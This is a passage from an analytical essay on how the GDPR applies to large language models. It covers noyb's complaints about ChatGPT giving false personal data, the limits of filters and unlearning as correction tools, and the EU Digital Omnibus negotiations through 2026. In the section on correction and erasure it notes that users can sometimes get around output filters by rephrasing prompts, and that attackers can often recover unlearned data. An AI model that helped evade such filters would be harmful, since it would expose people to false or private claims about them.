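The first of noyb's two complaints, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT repeatedly gave for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (noyb, 2024) reports that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it could not do so. OpenAI could block the date only by blocking all information about Schrems. According to IAPP, the company argued that this would violate its freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed about a public figure. The complaint also accused OpenAI of failing to disclose what data it processed about Schrems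 and where they came from.

The birth date is a better test of the law than the Holmen story. A bank that could not correct a customer's date of birth would not escape its duties by explaining how its database worked. Critics ask why a company should be treated more leniently because it chose a technology that is harder to correct. In *Large language models and data protection*, Privacy International applies this reasoning to technology in general, arguing that systems whose design cannot uphold people's rights "cannot be permitted just for the sake of innovation".

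An EDPB taskforce coordinating the national investigations of ChatGPT gave the critics further support in May 2024. Its report said that companies cannot excuse a failure to meet the GDPR's requirements by claiming that compliance is technically impossible. According to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, the taskforce wanted developers to warn users explicitly that generated text may be biased or made up. But ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* quotes its conclusion that such measures "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* notes that the report contained only "preliminary views".

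The taskforce's position is compatible with a duty of reasonable steps. A developer does not breach that duty by failing to do the impossible, but it must still take the steps that are available, such as making a model decline questions about private people. The critics have a stronger argument in Article 16, which gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and does not mention reasonable steps. Barczentewicz's essay does not address this right. If the right applies to the model as well as its answers, his argument about proportionality is harder to make.

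The critics' argument does not show that language models are illegal. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, said that a system that cannot produce accurate and transparent results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". That would restrict what a chatbot may say about people, but would not stop anyone from using the same model to translate a manual or write software. Public figures are the difficult case, because a chatbot that refused to discuss politicians would be much less useful as a source of information.

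Ireland's Data Protection Commission now has both complaints, and it also received the accuracy allegation that the Garante left undecided. Its report on its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has chapters on topics including transparency, legal basis, objection and children, but none on accuracy.

### What correction and erasure can achieve

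Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove links from its search results, according to figures that Staufer cites. A person who wants information removed from a language model has no equivalent of a web address to send, because the information is spread across the model's weights.

The quickest remedy is a filter on prompts or answers. In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as a child abuser and a fraudster, and gave out his address and telephone number. It attributed to him crimes from cases he had covered. A filter then stopped Copilot from using his name at all, according to Magnussen and Böhme (2026) in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*. This ended the false accusations but could also prevent readers and employers from finding his work. Users can also sometimes get around a filter by how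 they phrase a prompt.

Whether filtering satisfies the law depends partly on the dispute about storage. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that a company may not hide false data from users while still processing it internally. Barczentewicz points out that search engines do something similar. After a successful removal request, the page usually stays in the index and can still appear in searches that do not include the person's name. This is a good reply for facts that a model has memorised, provided the filter works about as reliably as removing a link.

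Retraining a model without certain documents is the surest way to remove their influence, but it is expensive and does not fix false statements that were never in the training data. Deleting every page about Holmen would not necessarily stop a model from falsely saying he committed a crime, and might remove information that contradicts the claim.

Unlearning methods, which take less computation than retraining, adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Most lack provable guarantees. Staufer notes that attackers can often recover the information, that removal is hard to confirm, and that the developer must first know what to remove. The same limits apply when someone objects, after training, to the use of their data.

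Unlearning also removes information without supplying a correct replacement. Magnussen and Böhme consider it better suited to outdated or plainly wrong facts than to errors like the one about Bernklau, where the crimes were real and only his role was false. Correcting an answer about a private person may even require giving the model more information about them, which is an odd result for a privacy law. For someone like Holmen, it is usually better for the model to decline to answer than to give a corrected answer. Magnussen and Böhme suggest penalising wrong answers about people more heavily in training, or teaching models to decline questions about people who are not famous. Barczentewicz lists such refusals among existing safeguards, so he and the critics could agree on them.

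Changes to the product can also help prevent false answers. By the time noyb filed the Holmen complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about people, and it no longer called him a murderer. Noyb objected that the false data might still be in the system, and that only retraining the whole model could make their removal certain. Developers can often stop a false answer and keep it from returning, but they cannot currently guarantee at reasonable cost that the data are gone. Whether they can comply therefore depends on which of these the law requires.

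### Whether models are becoming more accurate

Barczentewicz's optimism assumes that developers are reducing errors. Figures from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, give mixed support for this assumption. In October and November 2026, the firm found that leading models guessed on 4 to 59 percent of the questions they could not answer correctly.

These rates count false answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model with a lower rate can still give more false answers overall. Out of 100 questions, a model that answers 90 correctly and guesses wrongly on five of the other ten has a rate of 50 percent, while a model that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other 60 has a rate of 10 percent. The figures are also not comparable with the 3 to 27 percent that noyb quoted in 2024 for how often chatbots invent information, so they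 do not show a trend.

They do show that a leading model can avoid frequent guessing. That helps Barczentewicz answer the claim that the technology cannot improve, but it also raises the standard for what is reasonable. A developer whose model guesses half the time will find it harder to argue that it has taken every reasonable step if a competitor's model rarely guesses.

None of this measures errors about people. A test of factual knowledge needs questions with known answers, but little or nothing is on record about most private individuals, and a model should often decline to answer questions about them. The usual definitions of hallucination also exclude some errors about people, such as merging two people with the same name. Magnussen and Böhme call for a dedicated benchmark. They found very few documented cases of false answers about people, many of them revealed by complaints, and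 believe many more go unreported.

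## Enforcement and the attempt to amend the GDPR

Barczentewicz blames most of these problems on enforcement rather than on the text of the GDPR. In *A serious target for improving EU regulation*, he argues that its main provisions are sound but that data protection authorities apply them as if privacy outranked every other right. He also accuses them of keeping their guidance open-ended to preserve their freedom to act. His example is the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, a "laundry list of action items" that does not specify which steps would protect developers from a fine. In his view, such uncertainty can deter as effectively as a ban, because a start-up that cannot find out whether it complies may decide not to build anything.

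### A tribunal for data protection cases

Barczentewicz traces the problem to incentives. The GDPR gave authorities sweeping powers without a matching duty to consider the wider effects of their decisions. The same authority investigates a company, decides whether it broke the law and sets the fine, and it leaves the company to defend any interest other than privacy.

He proposes to split these roles. National authorities would still investigate, but in cross-border and other major cases they would have to present their findings to a new EU tribunal, which would decide the case and set any fine. Its members would include economists, business experts and generalist judges. They would have to explain in writing how each decision balanced data protection against other rights and economic interests. Officials modelled on the CJEU's advocates general would argue for those other interests. The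 tribunal could also refuse to approve EDPB guidelines before they became final.

Separating the investigator from the judge is a common safeguard, and the case for it doesn't depend on regulators' motives. Choosing the panel's members to counterbalance the authorities is more contentious. If authorities are strict because the law is strict, such a panel would weaken the law without a vote to amend it. Companies can already go to court, which is how OpenAI got its Italian fine overturned. Barczentewicz concedes that any new body could suffer the "ideological capture" he sees in the present one.

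In a later text, *GDPR reform*, Barczentewicz went further. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had suggested allowing the processing of personal data in general and prohibiting only certain harmful practices. Barczentewicz welcomed the idea, "if I understand it correctly", of removing Article 6, which requires a legal basis for processing. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the main provisions are sound, because the requirement is in the text of the GDPR and doesn't depend on an authority's interpretation.

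Barczentewicz argues that balanced enforcement would have made most changes to the GDPR's text unnecessary, but that authorities and courts have since built strict readings into the law, so both enforcement and the text need reform. This reconciles the two texts on clarifying legitimate interest or the definition of personal data, but it does not justify dropping Article 6. Article 8 of the EU Charter requires consent or "some other legitimate basis laid down by law", so legislators would have to put something in Article 6's place. Barczentewicz does not discuss this, although he rests much of his case for AI on the Charter.

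### How strict enforcement has been

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, makes the opposite diagnosis in *Why the EU's GDPR 'simplification' reforms could unravel hard-won protections* (2025). It describes enforcement as excessively slow, especially in cross-border cases involving the most powerful companies. It also says that most fines over the previous five years went to large, established organisations, and that early-stage start-ups were rarely fined except for clear and easily avoidable breaches. EDRi objects to weighing people's rights against a company's interests, which is close to the absolutism Barczentewicz describes. But this is a campaign group's position, and the EDPB accepts such weighing whenever a developer relies on legitimate interest.

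The authorities have also been milder towards the largest American developers than his language suggests. Italy's block of ChatGPT lasted four weeks, and Hamburg decided against urgent action over Meta's training plan. The Garante restricted DeepSeek in January 2025, but only after the company said that European law did not apply to it. None of these authorities acted on the view that language models are unlawful as such.

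This record weakens the claim that regulators want to prohibit the technology. It is less informative about the effects of legal uncertainty, because enforcement statistics do not include products that start-ups abandon for fear of a fine. Barczentewicz's essay gives no examples of such products. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a study by the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), offers some support for the concern about uncertainty. The study, which Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla supported, concludes that legal uncertainty has hindered European AI development and that compliance costs weigh most on small firms.

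One of his predictions was too pessimistic. In *Leaked GDPR reform*, written in late 2025, he praised the French authority for accepting that developers cannot filter out all sensitive data, but saw "no chance" that authorities across the EU would adopt this approach voluntarily. The EDPB accepted the same point in its draft guidelines on web scraping in July 2026. He could reply that the EDPB did so only once legislators were considering their own exception, and that its conditions are demanding.

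### What the Digital Omnibus would change for developers

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It addressed several of the legal questions about AI but would not create a tribunal.

A new Article 88c would state that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and operating AI systems. Developers already rely on this basis, but their main support for doing so is a non-binding EDPB opinion. Under Article 88c, opponents could no longer argue that training always needs consent, though developers would still have to pass the balancing test. In return, people would get an unconditional right to object, so developers could no longer refuse an objection on compelling grounds.

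CERRE calls this a gain but finds the drafting ambiguous. The proposal does not define the "operation" of AI, and it could allow member states to bring back a consent requirement. It also omits the interests of third parties. This omission matters for Barczentewicz's argument from the Charter because that argument depends on the interests of chatbot users.

A new exception in Article 9(2)(k) would cover special category data that remain in training material despite efforts to exclude them. The developer would have to try to avoid collecting such data and would have to delete any it found. If deletion took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The exception would apply to the newspaper report of the councillor's illness, which no current exception in Article 9 covers.

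Barczentewicz welcomed the exception when the draft leaked, but worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company can filter the answers of a chatbot it runs itself, but it cannot make other people keep the filter once it has published the weights. A strict reading of the duty to protect the data could therefore rule out publication.

The third change concerned the definition of personal data. Information would count as personal for an organisation only if that organisation could realistically identify the person. If a hospital replaced patients' names with codes, kept the key and sold the records to a developer with no means of identifying the patients, the records would fall outside the GDPR for the developer. A related provision, Article 41a, would let the Commission specify when such pseudonymised data cease to be personal. The new definition would make little difference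 to training on ordinary web pages, which are full of names.

According to Barczentewicz, noyb complained that companies would split up their work so that most handled only coded data. He thought this would be good for privacy, since fewer organisations could identify anyone. But patients would lose their rights against the developer, and its model might reproduce an unusual case history that a neighbour would recognise.

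### The Council's early drafts

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, must both agree to the Omnibus. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed that legitimate interest could support AI training but considered Article 88c unnecessary, as Roccia recounts in *A view from Brussels*. They also opposed the new definition of personal data. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept", according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

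ICLE supported the new definition and both AI provisions in its March comments to the Commission. It said the package's greatest weakness was that it did not address enforcement, because the same authorities would interpret the new exceptions. ICLE also argued that without Article 9(2)(k), developers would have to guarantee that they had excluded all sensitive data or abandon AI training in the EU. This was an overstatement, since the CJEU had already adapted Article 9 to search engines and the EDPB has since allowed for a similar approach to AI. But an exception in the GDPR itself would be more secure than an analogy to search engines in draft guidelines.

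By then the governments were moving in the opposite direction. Their first compromise dropped the new definition and the Commission's powers over pseudonymisation. EDRi welcomed both changes in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), but in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) it still asked legislators to reject the whole package. A second compromise, dated 15 April, also removed Article 88c.

Deleting the new article would have left Article 6 as it was, and developers could have kept relying on legitimate interest, though Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* made the deletion sound like a ban. Roccia, who heads the European branch of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, thought the deletion would still add uncertainty, because nobody could tell whether the governments disagreed with the provision or merely thought it unnecessary.

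Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, circulated a further draft on 21 May. It moved much of Article 88c into a recital, which can guide interpretation but is not binding like an article. It kept Article 9(2)(k) for "incidental and residual" data and excluded anything users type into prompts. It also called for an EDPB opinion on pseudonymisation, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

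In his response, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), Barczentewicz described the original Article 88c as a bargain in which developers got a clear legal basis and everyone else got an unconditional right to object. He noted that the draft had removed both. He objected even more to the EDPB's new tasks. In his view, an opinion on pseudonymisation would let the board define the limits of its own jurisdiction, and a recital would stop national authorities from contradicting its guidelines.

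The draft would have given the EDPB more influence but no more power to bind companies. Barczentewicz argues that this is a problem because courts generally do not review non-binding documents. In February 2026 the CJEU confirmed that companies can challenge the EDPB's binding decisions, but those are rare. When Meta challenged an EDPB opinion, the General Court dismissed the case because the opinion had no binding legal effect, and Meta appealed. This is better evidence for his institutional argument than anything he says about regulators' attitudes. Guidance can shape how every authority treats a developer, but the developer may have to wait for a decision against it before a court will consider the issue. His objection to the recital on national guidance is weaker, because he had himself complained that businesses could not count on consistent interpretation.

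Some governments also thought the draft achieved too little. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark said it was difficult to see any real simplification for AI, partly because the draft no longer included Article 88c. A last attempt by Cyprus failed in late June. Ireland took over the chair in July and reopened the provisions on AI, pseudonymisation and cookies in a questionnaire to governments.

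Barczentewicz was more hopeful in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse* (30 July 2026). He now considered the dispute over the definition of personal data mostly symbolic, because the EDPB had accepted in new guidelines on anonymisation that whether data is personal depends on who holds it. He doubted that the guidelines would help anyone apply this in practice, and wanted the Commission to issue rules that would give companies that followed them a strong presumption of compliance. He thought Article 9(2)(k) might be the reform with the most immediate consequences for AI.

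### The Council's October position and its critics

On 21 October 2026, the governments agreed on a position that restored the AI provision as an article, now numbered 88bis. It also brought back part of the Commission's idea about identifiability through a separate rule on pseudonymised data. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen 2026) explains that such data would not be personal data for a recipient unable to identify anyone, but passing it to someone who can identify people would again count as processing personal data.

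| Issue | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Cypriot draft, May 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Article 88c, with an unconditional right to object | Recital only, with the ordinary right to object | Article 88bis, with the ordinary right to object |
| Leftover special category data | New exception with duties to avoid, delete or protect | Exception narrowed to "incidental and residual" data | Narrow exception kept |
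| Definition of personal data | Depends on whether the holder can identify the person | Unchanged, with an explanatory recital | Unchanged, with a new rule on pseudonymised data |
| Explaining pseudonymisation | Commission | EDPB | EDPB |

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, although noyb listed Germany among its supporters.

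noyb's *AI* (2026) called the agreement a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group argues that it would automatically make processing lawful in the context of AI, including the use of decades-old chats and social media posts and of data about people who were never an AI company's customers. Its founder, Max Schrems, had already told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies.

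The word "automatically" is too strong if Cornelißen is right that the balancing test remains because it is part of legitimate interest. An article written for AI could still make authorities and courts more reluctant to find against a developer. Noyb is also right that the safeguards the Council mentions, such as the right to object under Article 21, would apply anyway. Barczentewicz has an overlapping complaint. In June he had asked for Article 88c to return together with the unconditional right to object, but the governments restored only the part that benefits developers.

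Noyb further argues that the change would mainly help large American companies, which hold the most data and have the capital to use it. CERRE regards the Omnibus as constructive overall, but also warns that several measures could strengthen large incumbents, which hold their own data and can more easily afford repeated compliance assessments. It considers redefining personal data the wrong way to promote innovation, since the definition sets the reach of a fundamental right. On erasure, CERRE asks for guidance based on what is technically feasible, and concludes that developers must build compliance into a model's design because they cannot reliably add it after training. Article 88bis would not solve that problem for a developer facing a late objection.

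The Parliament has not yet agreed on its own position. Its two lead committees left the AI provisions unchanged in their joint draft report in June, but members have since tabled 1,840 amendments to the package, some to strengthen people's rights and others to weaken them further. Alexandersson (2026) reports in *EU:s nya dataskyddsregler* that EDRi welcomed some of the Council's corrections in November but maintained its main criticisms, including those of the AI provisions.

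Final negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin only once the Parliament has a position. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) reports that in late November the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, hoped the Parliament would have one in the first quarter of 2027. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, expected the talks in Parliament to run past the usual target of February. Until the institutions agree, developers must work with the existing Articles 6 and 9 and the EDPB's interpretation of them.
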